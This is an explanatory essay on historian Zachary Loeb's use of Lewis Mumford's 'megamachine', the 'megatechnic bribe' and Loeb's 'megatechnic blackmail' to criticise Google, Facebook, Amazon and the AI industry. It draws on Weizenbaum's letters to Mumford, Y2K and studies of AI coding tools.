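# Zachary Loeb's use of Lewis Mumford's megamachine to criticize AI and big tech

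## Lewis Mumford's megamachine and Zachary Loeb's interest in it

Zachary Loeb is a historian of technology at Purdue University who writes about computing, disasters and past critics of technology, particularly Lewis Mumford (1895–1990). He finished his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2023. Mumford was an American writer on cities and machines who in the 1960s gave the name "megamachine" to a system of power that organizes people as if they were machine parts. Purdue describes Loeb's current book project, *Almost Midnight*, as a study of Y2K, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail when 1999 gave way to 2000. Loeb thinks little went wrong because programmers found a real problem and fixed it in time, though many people now remember Y2K as a false alarm. He told NPR in *Y2K* in December 2024 that when people do what a crisis requires, the public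 often remembers the crisis as a joke. That view gives him some reason not to dismiss past critics who warned of disaster.

Loeb made his main case for Mumford in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, an essay that *boundary 2 online* published in 2018, while he was a graduate student. He argues there that criticism of technology does not become obsolete along with the devices it mentions, and that Mumford, who wrote in the age of mainframes, anticipated the "digital turn". He finds "megamachine" a clunky word but a better shorthand for Google or the National Security Agency than most, because it covers the technical, political, economic and social sides of a powerful system. He also thinks Mumford can help explain why people stay in such a system while complaining about it, and he adds his own idea, "megatechnic blackmail", to that explanation. A later article by Loeb draws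 on letters that the computer scientist and AI critic Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to Mumford. Lybeck (2010) had already argued, in *The critical theory of Lewis Mumford*, that Mumford's criticism matters more as computers spread into social life.

Loeb draws on the gloomy Mumford of the postwar years. In the 1920s and 1930s, Casey Blake writes in *Lewis Mumford* (1991), Mumford hoped that social science and new industrial inventions would help people build a shared civic life. He wrote *Technics and Civilization* (1934), his history of the machine, in those years. His son Geddes was killed in the war in 1944, and a year later the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to Halton's *A Brief Biography of Lewis Mumford (1895-1990)*, Mumford was already a critic of nuclear weapons by 1946. In 1959 he called *Technics and Civilization* "something of a museum piece",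 because he had wrongly assumed when writing it that people were losing their faith in the machine.

### Democratic and authoritarian technics

Mumford used "technics" to mean tools and machines together with the skills, habits and organization that go with them. This broad meaning let him call a technology democratic or authoritarian, which would make little sense if he meant only the hardware. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) first defined democracy as final authority belonging to the whole community rather than to any institution or group within it. He then proposed that democratic and authoritarian technics have existed side by side since late Neolithic times.

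Democratic technics is small-scale production that rests mainly on human skill and animal energy. It may use machines, but it always stays under "the active direction of the craftsman or the farmer". Mumford's examples are the textiles of Damascus and the pottery of fifth-century Athens. A weaver might pay tribute to a despot, but in Mumford's account the despot's orders did not affect the cloth. Democratic technics is limited in what it can achieve, but it adapts easily and recovers from disasters because it is widespread and requires little.

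Authoritarian technics is large and centrally controlled, and it reduces people to parts of a system. Mumford dated it to around the fourth millennium BC, when kings first joined technical invention and scientific observation to central political control. His early example is the work army, a mass of forced laborers whom a ruler could assign, standardize and replace. He also counted the nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers of his own time as authoritarian technics, and he called their inventors "the pyramid builders of our own age".

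Mumford's more recent example was the astronaut John Glenn. The automatic controls of Glenn's capsule, operated from a remote center, malfunctioned in flight, and Glenn survived by taking over himself. Mumford quoted what Glenn said afterwards, "Now let man take over!", as the first public support for his thesis. The example is odd, since few things were more centrally organized than the American space program. But it does show that Mumford cared about whether the person doing a thing could still direct it.

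Loeb writes that Mumford considered small, autonomy-promoting technologies "inherently" democratic, a firmer claim than Mumford made in his essay. Mumford denied that the danger came from any particular discovery or electronic invention, and blamed a system, centuries old in its modern form, that had made control over nature and finally over people the chief purpose of life. Yet he also named the computer as an authoritarian product. He never settled in the essay whether a computer is authoritarian by its nature or only because of the system that builds it, and the question matters a great deal once people have computers at home.

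### The pyramid as a machine made of people

Loeb notes that Mumford dropped this pair of terms after coining "megamachine". Mumford set out the idea in a 1966 article, *The First Megamachine*, and developed it in the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970). His example was the Great Pyramid at Giza. Its base is 755 feet square, its sides differ by less than eight inches, and the slab over the burial chamber weighs fifty tons. By Mumford's account, the Egyptians who built it had levers, ramps and sledges, but no wheel, pulley or screw. He concluded that the workforce itself must have been the machine.

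The king, who spoke as a god, gave the order to build and punished disobedience with mutilation or death. The priests kept the calendar, watched the stars and supplied the knowledge needed to align each face of the pyramid with a point of the compass. They guarded that knowledge, because people who could check the priests would soon stop believing they were infallible. A bureaucracy of scribes, messengers, overseers and gang bosses, which Mumford called the "transmission gear", passed commands down unaltered. It also rounded up the workers and collected the taxes that fed them. Skilled craftsmen and an army of laborers did the building. The state drafted the laborers from the farms every three months and drilled them to do one task exactly as instructed. Mumford estimated the machine's total power at 100,000 manpower, or roughly 10,000 horsepower.

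Mumford meant "machine" literally. The nineteenth-century engineer Franz Reuleaux had defined a machine, more or less, as a combination of resistant parts, each with its own function, that transmits motion and performs work under human control. Mumford argued that the labor army fit every part of this definition, since its discipline reduced each worker to a few mechanical motions. He thought archaeologists had missed this first great machine in history because its parts were people, who went home when the work stopped.

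The archaeologist Mark Lehner, whose view Library of Social Science reports, considers it highly doubtful that a central bureaucracy conscripted people by force across Egypt. He thinks that village heads and local rulers sent crews in rotation. There are also signs that workers had their families with them, a varied diet and medical care. If so, Mumford's account of the scale and division of labor still holds, but his picture of men without "any trace of autonomy" does not. Mumford himself noted that the workers painted names such as "Vigorous Gang" on the blocks, which looks more like team pride than mechanical obedience. In partial defense of Mumford, Swer (2004) argues in *Technics and (para)praxis* that he never intended his history as history proper, and used it as a kind of psychoanalysis to make a society face the origins of its compulsions. On this reading, his account of the pyramids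 is a model of how command works, but a poor source on the Fourth Dynasty.

In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)*, Mumford (1970) argued that the modern megamachine had the same main roles as the ancient one. In the American effort that produced the atomic bomb, the wartime president took the place of the king and a secret enclave of scientists took the place of the priesthood, surrounded by a vastly enlarged bureaucracy, military and industry. Mumford thought war was the ideal condition for assembling a megamachine, and a permanent threat of war the surest way to hold it together afterwards. He saw its products, including reactors, rockets, superhighways and underground control centers, as the modern equivalent of the pyramids.

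The old machine was made of people, who tire, feel disgust and sometimes refuse, but the new one replaced many of them with mechanical parts. Mumford pointed out that Aztec priests had to threaten onlookers who turned away from the sacrifices, while the men in a missile bunker could kill a hundred million people by pressing a button and never see one of them. Such a weapon replaces an army that might have refused, and automation likewise replaces workers in the workshop and the office. In 1964 Mumford had already written that automatic control cured the most serious weakness of authoritarian technics, its reliance on human parts with purposes of their own. For the people who remained, rewards replaced much of the punishment, an arrangement he also sketched in 1964 and developed in 1970 as the megatechnic bribe.

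### "Absolutely irresistible" and "ultimately beneficial"

Mumford thought a megamachine needed more than force and rewards to hold it together. In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, Mumford (1967) wrote that the ancient megamachine's one lasting contribution was "the myth of the machine itself", the belief that the machine is "absolutely irresistible" and, for anyone who does not oppose it, "ultimately beneficent". Loeb usually writes "beneficial", which loses the suggestion that the power means well but doesn't affect his argument.

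The two halves of the belief have different effects. People who think a system irresistible see no point in disobeying it. Mumford cites a modern scholar of Mesopotamia who says that people there either believed their rulers could not be wrong or thought it useless to dispute with them. Resignation alone makes for sullen workers, but the kings also built canals, walls and cities with glazed and gilded temples, and Mumford allowed that even "the meanest drudge" could take pride in them. In Egypt people saluted the Pharaoh's name with the words "Life, Prosperity, Health" because they took the king's welfare to be their own.

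Mumford thought the system needs this belief because a king cannot personally coerce a hundred thousand people. The king needs soldiers and overseers, who are themselves parts of the machine and must also obey. If enough of them stop accepting his command as beyond challenge, the machine breaks into smaller units or vanishes, as a routed army does when its chain of command fails. As evidence, Mumford offered the revolt that broke up Egypt "soon" after the Great Pyramids, though the Old Kingdom lasted several centuries more.

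The argument is strong for a machine made of people but weaker for one made of missiles and computers, which have no beliefs to give up. Mumford remained hopeful nevertheless. In a 1970 line that Blake quotes, he promised those who had thrown off the myth that the gates of the "technocratic prison" would open as soon as they chose to walk out. That promise is hard to reconcile with his claim that automation had ended the old dependence on obedience. One possible answer is his remark in the 1966 article that automated factories only conceal "the human components essential even to automation". If people are still essential somewhere in the system, their refusal still matters. Swer finds another answer in Mumford's psychology. On his reading, Mumford thought that machines take their character from human wishes and fears, so a change of mind can eventually change technics. Swer calls this position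 "technological voluntarism".

### The computer as the king's eye

Mumford had already discussed record-keeping in the 1967 volume, where he argued that temple and palace officials first used writing to count grain, cattle and pottery, and that whoever kept the granary's accounts could control everyone who ate from it. Written orders also let superiors identify who had failed to carry them out. He mentioned an early Egyptian royal mace that records 120,000 prisoners, 400,000 oxen and 1,422,000 goats, and he considered the arithmetic a greater feat than the capture.

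By 1970 computers were used for this work, on a scale no scribe could match. Ancient rulers claimed to see everything, and a computer that gathered records on everyone would make the claim true. Mumford called it "the Eye of the reinstated Sun God", after the god whose authority the Pharaohs claimed. In the passage Loeb quotes, "no action, no conversation, and possibly in time no dream or thought" would escape it, and no disobedience would go unpunished. Mumford thought the loss of privacy was less harmful than what he called "the total destruction of autonomy", in which people stop directing their own lives because the system can always observe and correct them.

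Mumford wrote that the purpose of the megamachine was "to furnish and process an endless quantity of data" in order to expand the power system and secure its dominance. Data gives the system more control, and more control lets it collect more data. The process has no outside goal, such as a finished tomb, that would set a stopping point. Loeb reads this passage as a warning about "big data", written decades before the term was common.

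Mumford thought the enthusiasm for computers was overdone. He pointed to a computer failure during the Apollo 11 moon landing and doubted that a computer could ever invent a new program from scratch. He accepted that computers were useful so long as the people using them kept "the right for ultimate decision", but he feared what would follow if they gave up that right. He wrote to his friend Frederic Osborn, a British planner, that in a megamachine with the computer fully installed, "no decision from birth to death would be left to the individual." In the book, he insisted that such a future was possible but not predetermined.

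Mumford was less clear about who would be in charge of it. In the letter to Osborn, he put everyone's life in the hands of "those who control the system", and Loeb takes him to be forecasting more power for people who already have it. But in 1964 Mumford had placed authority in the system itself and described its managers and scientists as trapped in their own creation. In 1970 he went further and gave a "Central Computer" the place of the divine king. In a passage that McLuhan's New Sciences reprints in *Mumford on McLuhan*, the controllers who build the final machine become its last sacrificial victims. Mumford wrote as though both descriptions were true. The difference matters to a critic, who can hold rulers to account for what they do with a machine but would find it much harder to say what anyone could demand of a machine that controls its rulers.

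## Loeb's argument about Google, Facebook and Amazon

Mumford expected a single Central Computer to watch everyone. Loeb wrote in 2018 that the watching was divided among a handful of companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. They record what people search for, what they consider buying, what they buy, how they interact with their friends and what they like. The companies also compete for this data, so each has a reason to collect as much as it can. Collecting it gives them power over people, but that power doesn't explain why people who know about the collection put up with it, which is what most of Loeb's argument is about.

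Loeb calls the users of these platforms "cogs supplying an endless stream of data". The comparison with Mumford's pyramid gangs is loose, because an Egyptian hauling a block knew he was working and followed an overseer's instructions, while someone who posts a holiday photograph on Facebook does so by choice and produces data as a by-product. But she does resemble the laborer in that the system doesn't need her in particular. Hesselberth (2018), in *Discourses on disconnectivity and the right to disconnect*, reviewed research on people who avoid digital technology, including the work of the network critic Ulises Mejias. Mejias argues that platforms create a market with many sellers of data and only a few wholesale buyers, such as Google, Facebook or the National Security Agency. Such a buyer can lose any one seller without noticing, which comes close to what Mumford meant by a replaceable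 part.

### The megatechnic bribe

In 1964 Mumford asked why his age had surrendered "so easily" to authoritarian technics. He answered that the new system, unlike the old ones, had accepted one principle of democracy, that everyone should have a share in the goods. People could now claim food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities that even a privileged minority had hardly known before. He called this "a magnificent bribe". In exchange, people had to ask for nothing that the system did not provide and take everything it did provide, in the amounts that suited the system. Someone who wants only the telephone is therefore already breaking the terms. In a 1970 passage that Loeb quotes, Mumford wrote that the two unforgivable sins in such a society would be "continence and selectivity".

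The bribe works only if the goods it offers are worth having. Mumford himself asked whether the system wasn't a fair bargain, and said he would not "belittle, still less deny" the many admirable products it had brought. By 1970 his list of bribes included refrigerators, cars, telephones, televisions, washing machines and the computer. In Real Life's *The Magnificent Bribe* (2021), Loeb points out that Mumford rode in cars, flew on planes and talked with friends on the telephone. Loeb describes the bribe as a deal that people should not mistake for a gift. On this account, people are right that the goods are useful but may misjudge what they give up in exchange, which Mumford took to be control over their own lives.

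Mumford did not always describe the goods so generously. Mumford (1970) wrote in *The Myth of the Machine* that the modern megamachine had partly replaced overt coercion with a subtler kind, "which substitutes rewards, or seeming rewards, for punishments". Seeming rewards would make a poor bribe, and if the rewards are themselves coercive, "bribe" is not quite the right word, because a person can refuse a bribe. Loeb keeps to the version in which the goods are real, which defenders of the technology industry would find harder to dismiss.

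Loeb also uses the idea to answer a question Mumford left open, whether a home computer counts as democratic technics. Loeb thinks Mumford would have seen it as a "democratic seeming gadget" that draws people into an authoritarian system, even though it is small and its owner decides what to do with it. People get a share of the system's goods and mistake it for a share of the control. Loeb infers this from what Mumford wrote about mainframes. The inference fits a computer connected to Google and Facebook all day much better than one that only runs its owner's programs.

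Mumford's worst fear was that people who accepted the megamachine's bribe would lose their other choices. In 1964 he wrote that "once one opts for the system no further choice remains", and in 1970 that "no other choices will remain". In Real Life, Loeb takes this to mean that the other choices disappear once enough people have taken the bribe. The claim is false of a single person, since people do sell their cars and close their accounts. Cars, which Mumford accused of destroying cities, show how the choices can disappear. A man who buys a car can still walk to work, but once nearly everyone has bought one, planners lay out the city for drivers, and walking becomes impractical even for people who never wanted a car. Mumford insisted that he was warning about what might happen, not predicting it, but by 2021 Loeb thought it had happened.

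### Megatechnic blackmail

Loeb says that once the bribe has largely succeeded, "megatechnic blackmail" takes over, and people stay because they are afraid of what they would lose by leaving rather than for the sake of something good. A bribe works on someone who doesn't yet have what is offered, and by the time Loeb wrote, few people still needed persuading to use a computer. Many computer users could list the harms of social media but stayed anyway. The bribe continues alongside the blackmail because companies still have to win people over to each new product.

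Loeb describes this in general terms, but an imaginary user can illustrate it. She joins Facebook because it lets her find old schoolmates and share photographs with them for free. This is the bribe, and Facebook delivers what it promised. Over the next few years, her friends stop sending invitations any other way, and she starts using her Facebook account to log in to other websites. Then she reads about what the company does with her data, and she no longer much enjoys the site. She might well refuse to join if she were deciding now, but leaving would mean losing the invitations, the logins and the news of people she would never telephone. So she stays and posts her complaints about Facebook there. A better site may exist, but her friends aren't on it, and Loeb gives this as the main reason why new social networks fail to displace Facebook.

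Economists would call most of this a network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Loeb adds that users who stay aren't necessarily content, so if he is right, a company can't cite its billions of users as proof that they are.

Loeb cites three authors as evidence. The first is José van Dijck, a media scholar whose history of social media, *The Culture of Connectivity* (2013), covers Facebook, Twitter, Flickr, YouTube and Wikipedia. She calls Google and Facebook "ubiquitous" and "inescapable". Loeb quotes her statements that opting out "is hardly an option" and that "the norm is stronger than the law". Friends and colleagues expect people to have an account, even though no law requires one. Van Dijck describes this pressure well, but her evidence is the history of five platforms, so it shows more about how the companies made leaving difficult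 than about what happens to people who leave.

For *Media refusal and conspicuous non-consumption*, Laura Portwood-Stacer interviewed 20 Facebook abstainers and read about 100 articles and web pages from 2006 to early 2012. Loeb quotes her remark that abstaining is "a privilege in itself", which is not available to everyone. The abstainers saw their refusal as criticism of the platform, but Hesselberth reports that other people tended to see it as elitism, unsociability or fear of technology. Scientific American's *On "Media Refusal and Conspicuous Non-Consumption"* describes two of the abstainers. Billy listened to vinyl records and felt like an "old man" for reading a printed newspaper. For Bruce and the men in his family, staying off Facebook fit an ideal of rugged independence, so it may have done them little social harm and even flattered them. The study supports Loeb's claim that people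 who refuse suffer socially for it. It can't show that fear of this keeps everyone else on Facebook, because it looked at people who had already refused.

The psychologist Sherry Turkle interviewed people who had not refused the bribe. Loeb cites her finding that young people say smartphones and social media have filled friendship with a "Fear of Missing Out". Turkle (2022), in *The Flight from Conversation*, a chapter of a book first published in 2015, gives several cases close to what Loeb has in mind. One college junior wants her friends to put their phones away at breakfast but doesn't ask, because they would find it "really weird". Two other students don't look forward to a future with their present phones and apps, but can't imagine an alternative. Other interviews fit less well. A student who checked her phone during a seminar felt "compelled" to find out who was interested in her,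 which sounds more like a craving than a fear of leaving. And a group of 25 young people in Boston, who kept up a group chat on their phones while Turkle interviewed them, struck her as happy with it, so the bribe was still working for them.

A finding that Loeb does not use may support him better than any of these. Hesselberth cites a 2013 study by Baumer and colleagues that identified "lagging resistance", which means wanting to quit but not having done so. This describes Loeb's unhappy user exactly, though the term doesn't explain why she hasn't quit. Two other studies in the review attribute the failure to quit to weak self-control and people's dislike of losses. Hesselberth objects that such explanations hold individuals responsible for conditions they did not create, and Loeb would surely agree. But dislike of losses is similar to what Loeb calls blackmail, and both could keep the same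 person from quitting.

"Blackmail" is a strong word for this, because a blackmailer makes a threat that he can withdraw, and neither Facebook nor her friends are threatening the imaginary user. Facebook does profit from her reluctance to leave, though, and has every reason to keep leaving difficult. The term also fills a gap in Mumford's account. Mumford thought that rewards had replaced much of the punishment, but this leaves out people who no longer find the rewards worth having. In Loeb's version, the punishment for these people is what they would lose by leaving, and no overseer has to inflict it.

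### What critics may and may not say

Mumford described the myth of the machine as the belief that the system was irresistible and, for those who did not oppose it, ultimately beneficial. Loeb adds a third claim to the myth, that pushing back is "unforgivably detrimental". He doesn't say to whom, but he probably means both the people who resist and everyone else. Some of his examples suggest that resisters face "an invisible life on the margins". Others suggest that they are accused of harming everyone else by sending them back to live in caves. Mumford had already written that the system's defenders regard living independently of it as a kind of sabotage.

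The new clause is useful because the old ones have become harder to believe. After repeated scandals, few people can say with conviction that Facebook is beneficial, but they can still accept the whole arrangement if they think opposing it would be worse.

Loeb uses this to separate criticism that people accept from criticism that they don't. A critic may say that a company should take more care over some social problem, but not that the world would be better without the company. In some circumstances a critic may say "don't use Facebook", but never "don't use the Internet". These examples draw the line in slightly different places, since a critic who tells everyone to leave Facebook presumably doesn't hope that it will prosper. In both, though, criticism is acceptable if the system can absorb it and perhaps run better because of it. The system can absorb a campaign to quit Facebook because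 people who quit mostly go somewhere else online. Hesselberth makes a similar point, that someone who has left Facebook may be a fanatical user of Twitter. Critics whose objections the system can't absorb are called Luddites and technophobes.

Loeb sees a sign of this pressure in popular writers on technology who say in their opening pages that they are not against it. He names none, but Turkle and Mejias both make similar statements. Turkle writes in her second chapter that "my argument is not anti-technology. It's pro-conversation." Mejias, whom Hesselberth quotes, promises not to promote "a network Luddism" because "no responsible person can afford to be a luddite". His remark fits Loeb's point well, since his stated reason for rejecting Luddism is the risk to the critic. Turkle's does not, because she tells readers that they needn't give up their phones, and nothing in the chapter suggests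 that she secretly thinks they should.

Loeb makes the same kind of statement himself halfway through the 2018 essay, where he says that his reading "should not be taken as a curmudgeonly rejection of technology as such". It seems much more likely that he meant this than that he was giving in to the pressure he describes, and the same may be true of many of the writers he had in mind. Their disclaimers show that they expect readers to suspect them of hating technology, but not what they would have written otherwise.

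### The companies and the system they belong to

The 2018 essay describes Google, Facebook and Amazon inconsistently. Loeb first calls them "almost scarily apt manifestations of the megamachine". He says they bring together the political, economic, military, bureaucratic and royal elements that Mumford required, and that their kings are the men who head the tech empires. A few lines later he writes that the companies are "not the megamachine, but rather examples of megatechnics", and that the megamachine is the broader system they belong to.

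The difference matters to anyone who wants to curb these companies. If Facebook is itself a megamachine, a government that breaks it up dismantles a megamachine, and a government that limits the data it may collect reduces the megamachine's ability to watch people. Authorities were already interested in this kind of remedy when van Dijck wrote *The Culture of Connectivity*, which covers investigations of Google by the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission over possible monopoly.

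If Facebook is only one part of the megamachine, breaking it up would produce several smaller companies that collect the same data and sell it to the same customers. Users could choose among these companies, but for Loeb they would still be choosing within the megamachine. Regulation might even strengthen it, since people would have less reason to object to a Facebook that behaved better.

Loeb's considered view is clearly that the companies are parts of a larger megamachine, and it is the better view. He never says what is military about Facebook, but on this view he doesn't need to, because the state supplies the armies. The view also agrees with Mumford, who described the American megamachine of the 1950s as tying "once separate and independent enterprises" into a central organization. But it makes the argument less useful to a reformer, because if the system is always larger than whichever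 company a government is dealing with, every reform will look like a minor adjustment.

Loeb's own idea of blackmail suggests that some adjustments would not be minor. He says that leaving is so hard partly because control is in fewer hands. A rule that let the imaginary user quit Facebook and still exchange messages with her friends there would remove much of her reason to stay, even if the rest of the megamachine didn't change. Employers can also change norms. Hesselberth describes how Volkswagen, from about 2012, and later BMW held back or deleted work email that arrived after hours, after pressure from their labor council. An employee who ignored evening email alone might have looked lazy, but no one ran that risk when no one could receive any. Loeb proposes neither remedy, and neither would satisfy someone who wanted the whole system gone.

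In 1964 Mumford proposed cutting the system back "to a point at which it will permit human alternatives" while keeping the genuine advantages of modern technics. For the car, his example was redesigning cities for people on foot. The equivalent for Facebook might be to ensure that people without an account can still find out when the school play is.

### The bribe without the blackmail

Three years later, Loeb returned to the subject in an essay for Real Life, this time without using the word "blackmail". He begins with a cycle that he found depressingly familiar. A newspaper exposes something a tech company has done, commentators express outrage, people call on the authorities to act, little changes, and a few weeks later the cycle repeats. Meanwhile, the people who are outraged keep posting, streaming and ordering for next-day delivery. Loeb attributes this almost entirely to the bribe.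 He adds that companies keep offering new bribes, from better phone cameras to self-driving cars and artificial intelligence, and promote them partly as cures for the problems that the last ones caused.

Loeb's later essay still describes much of what he had earlier called blackmail, but in different terms. It says that luxuries turn into necessities, that Facebook has become "essential infrastructure" for many people, and that going without a smartphone is now more a sign of privilege than having one. This wording may fit Facebook better, since people also depend on the water company and nobody calls that blackmail. But dependence alone doesn't explain why people who could manage perfectly well without a platform are embarrassed to say so. The 2018 essay offered an explanation, while the later one only remarks in passing that people who called the machines false idols were treated as heretics.

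The later essay also spends more time on what Mumford did not oppose. Loeb had said in 2018 that the gadgets as such were not the problem, and he builds much of the Real Life essay around that point. He quotes Mumford's view that people should not reject new products out of hand, and his advice to examine a technology's "accompanying deficits" before accepting it unconditionally. This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to buy smart glasses, but it is less useful to the woman who joined Facebook years ago and now has trouble leaving.

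## How far the argument reaches artificial intelligence

Loeb has written about both Mumford and AI, but he seldom applies Mumford's ideas directly to AI. In his 2021 essay for Real Life, he mentions AI once, in a list of new bribes that also includes virtual reality headsets and NFTs, a kind of digital collectible. He wrote the essay about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he treats AI in it as one more product for sale. His longer work on AI is historical and concerns a man who wrote one of the first chatbots and then spent decades warning people about computers.

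### Weizenbaum's letters to Mumford

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. The program turned what a user typed back into a question, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, which Weizenbaum thought of as a parody. He was disturbed that psychiatrists took it seriously, and that his secretary, who knew the program understood nothing, behaved as though he had walked in on a private conversation. He had earlier written a program that played five-in-a-row and had measured its success by how many people it fooled and for how long. But he had assumed that once someone explained how such a program worked, "its magic crumbles away", whereas ELIZA's users wanted to keep the illusion.

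In an article for *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews*, Loeb argues that Weizenbaum, who is often described as a lone dissenter, belonged to a "community of criticism". Loeb's main evidence is Weizenbaum's letters to Mumford, and the ones he quotes run from 1972 to 1984. Mumford's replies have not survived, so his side of the friendship is known mostly from what Weizenbaum wrote about it.

Weizenbaum was working on *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), his case against giving computers tasks that require wisdom, when he wrote the early letters. He told Mumford in 1973 that he was as frightened as a layman who had to perform surgery. Mumford read the whole manuscript. He also persuaded Weizenbaum that a warning humanists had been shouting for ages might count for more if it came from a member of the scientific establishment. Weizenbaum credited him with this in the book. John McCarthy,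 one of the founders of AI research, complained that Weizenbaum had learned his writing style from Mumford, which delighted Weizenbaum.

The letters are good evidence of friendship and encouragement, but weaker evidence that Mumford changed Weizenbaum's mind about computers. Weizenbaum was already calling computers potentially dangerous at a symposium in 1965, and telling his colleagues to learn to refuse some kinds of work. Mumford's influence is clearer in a 1972 article, where Weizenbaum drew on the myth of the machine to argue that people had "abdicated to technology the very duty to formulate questions".

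Loeb thinks Mumford and Weizenbaum shared the view that computing allows only questions to which a computer is the answer. People who have a computer look for problems it can process. They describe other problems to fit it, and eventually stop noticing what the description left out. Weizenbaum called the computer "a solution looking for a problem". Loeb points out that Mumford had praised the mathematician Norbert Wiener for worrying that technicians were starting to see the world only as data a computer could handle.

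For instance, a clinic with too few therapists might ask how well a program can do therapy, and it could run a trial to find out. Why the clinic has too few therapists is a question about pay and budgets, and a program can't be the answer to it. The claim makes more sense if it is about which questions institutions pay to investigate. It can't literally mean that computers reject questions about budgets, because a modern chatbot will discuss those too.

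One of the letters supports Loeb's idea that critics hold back for fear of the consequences. In March 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that many colleagues had thanked him for his book and shared his concerns but "have not uttered them publicly". This is better evidence than the disclaimers in popular books that Loeb used in 2018, because these colleagues held views they weren't expressing, though it is still one man's account to a sympathetic friend. Two years later Weizenbaum told Mumford that the world was getting worse exponentially while his own efforts could increase only linearly.

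Mumford never settled whether the rulers or the machine held the power. Weizenbaum blamed people, including those in his own profession. He called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", since anyone who believes a technology is coming regardless will not feel responsible for building it. This is the "absolutely irresistible" half of Mumford's myth, applied to engineers instead of the public.

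### Y2K as a guide to AI

Loeb also writes a blog, LibrarianShipwreck. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Roughly Daily's *On the one hand the computer makes it possible in principle* (2023) reprinted the end of a LibrarianShipwreck post about Weizenbaum's warnings. The post closes with five questions that Weizenbaum published in 1978, including who benefits from technological progress and who its victims are, what limits people should impose on computing, and what the computer does to human dignity. According to the post, these questions were still "almost never asked" in 2023.

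That was doubtful even then. By May 2026, Loeb was making nearly the opposite complaint in *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026), arguing that technology executives and financiers now talk about AI catastrophes so often that people may overlook duller dangers. He uses Y2K as an example of such a danger.

In the 1960s computer memory was expensive, so programmers saved some by storing the year 1950 as 50, which works as long as every date falls in the same century. In 1999 a computer could subtract 50 from 99 and correctly calculate that someone born in 1950 was 49. In 2000 it would subtract 50 from 00 and get minus 50. Some systems would keep running, while others would record the wrong number or stop working, and it was almost impossible to predict which. By the time memory became cheap, two-digit years were in a federal standard of 1968 and an American national standard of 1971, though both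 allowed longer dates where the century mattered. The computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" about two-digit years in 1971, but the concern did not become widespread until a few years before the end of the century.

Loeb thinks AI may be taking the same route. Organizations bring it into daily procedures to save time and money, and it becomes part of banking, telecommunications and the oil and gas industry. A person who avoids AI then still depends on it, just as someone who never touched a computer in 1999 depended on computers for electricity. Y2K is strong evidence for this point about dependence, but it is a poorer guide to how AI might fail, because the date fault was a single known error with a deadline, and programmers could search their code for it.

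Loeb does not cite Mumford in this essay or its notes, though some of the reasoning is similar. Two-digit dates became hard to avoid, much as Mumford feared large technical systems would. But Loeb blames "efficiency and cost effectiveness", since the programmers of the 1960s wanted to save memory, whereas Mumford's kings and priests wanted power.

The essay also covers people whose situation fits neither the bribe nor the blackmail. Loeb's unhappy Facebook user accepted something good and could still leave by giving something up. But if a bank uses AI to screen loan applications, an applicant gets nothing for going along with it and can't get out by deleting an app.

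Conor McGlynn, a doctoral candidate in public policy at Harvard, explicitly applies Mumford's ideas to AI. Writing in Compact, he starts from a talk in which Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, called self-improving AI a "promised land" that people must reach without killing everybody on the way. McGlynn sees this as an example of the myth of the machine. He argues that believers in the myth credit technology with the benefits and blame people for the harms, so they think a student who lets AI do the thinking has failed to adapt and a worker who fears replacement needs retraining. Weizenbaum had complained to Mumford about the same "very neat trick" in 1976, after hearing the historian Melvin Kranzberg attack Mumford at a conference.

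McGlynn goes further and argues that many people who warn of AI disaster share the faith, since they want to "realize the benefits while mitigating the risks". This seems unfair. Someone can want a new cancer drug and still think it isn't worth risking extinction to get it. Mumford himself advised people to weigh a technology's benefits against its deficits.

### Coding tools, first attractive and then required

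AI coding tools are a good test of Loeb's two terms, although the example is not his. A programmer might try one because it writes the tedious parts of her work. She finishes early and likes it. This is the bribe, and the tool does what its maker promised. Then her employer sees how fast she works and raises the target. She now needs the tool to meet it, so giving it up would put her job at risk.

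*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had set such a target, ordering a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (code changes proposed for review) per developer did double, and the share later reverted did not rise. By that measure the goods are real. But these figures measure output, so they don't show whether the developers had liked the tools before the order or what happened to anyone who refused.

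The order makes the programmer's case different from the Facebook user's. "Blackmail" fits her situation better because an employer can make and withdraw threats, whereas nobody was threatening the Facebook user. She is also closer to Mumford's pyramid laborer, who had an overseer. Unless her employer also raises her pay, she may have lost most of the bribe. A tool that doubled her speed might have given her free afternoons under the old target, but her employer gets that time under the new one.

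Mumford wanted the people who use computers to make the final decisions, which a programming team does mainly when it reviews code. If the number of changes doubles but the time for review stays the same, reviewers can spend only half as long on each change. The steady rate of reversions suggests that the quality of the code did not fall much, at least during the study, but it is not a good measure of how well the reviewers understood what they approved.

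But a programmer who hates one firm's rule can look for an employer that doesn't have it. Mumford's warning about vanishing choices would come true for her only if such employers became hard to find.

### Is the AI industry a megamachine?

In 2018 Loeb concluded that the big technology companies are parts of a megamachine that also includes the state. How well this view fits the AI industry depends on whether the companies, their suppliers and the government work as one system.

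In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Contracts on this scale tie many other businesses to Anthropic's plans, and they also constrain Anthropic, which has to keep selling more AI to pay for them. Mumford's description of managers trapped in their own creation fits this situation better than his description of a king.

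The companies have also reached an agreement with the government. In December 2026 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The agreement carries out a White House accord of that September. When a president and the largest firms in an industry arrange its rules together, it looks a lot like Mumford's union of political and economic power. But the commitments are voluntary, and outside audits are odd for a megamachine, since the Egyptian priests guarded their knowledge so that nobody could check it.

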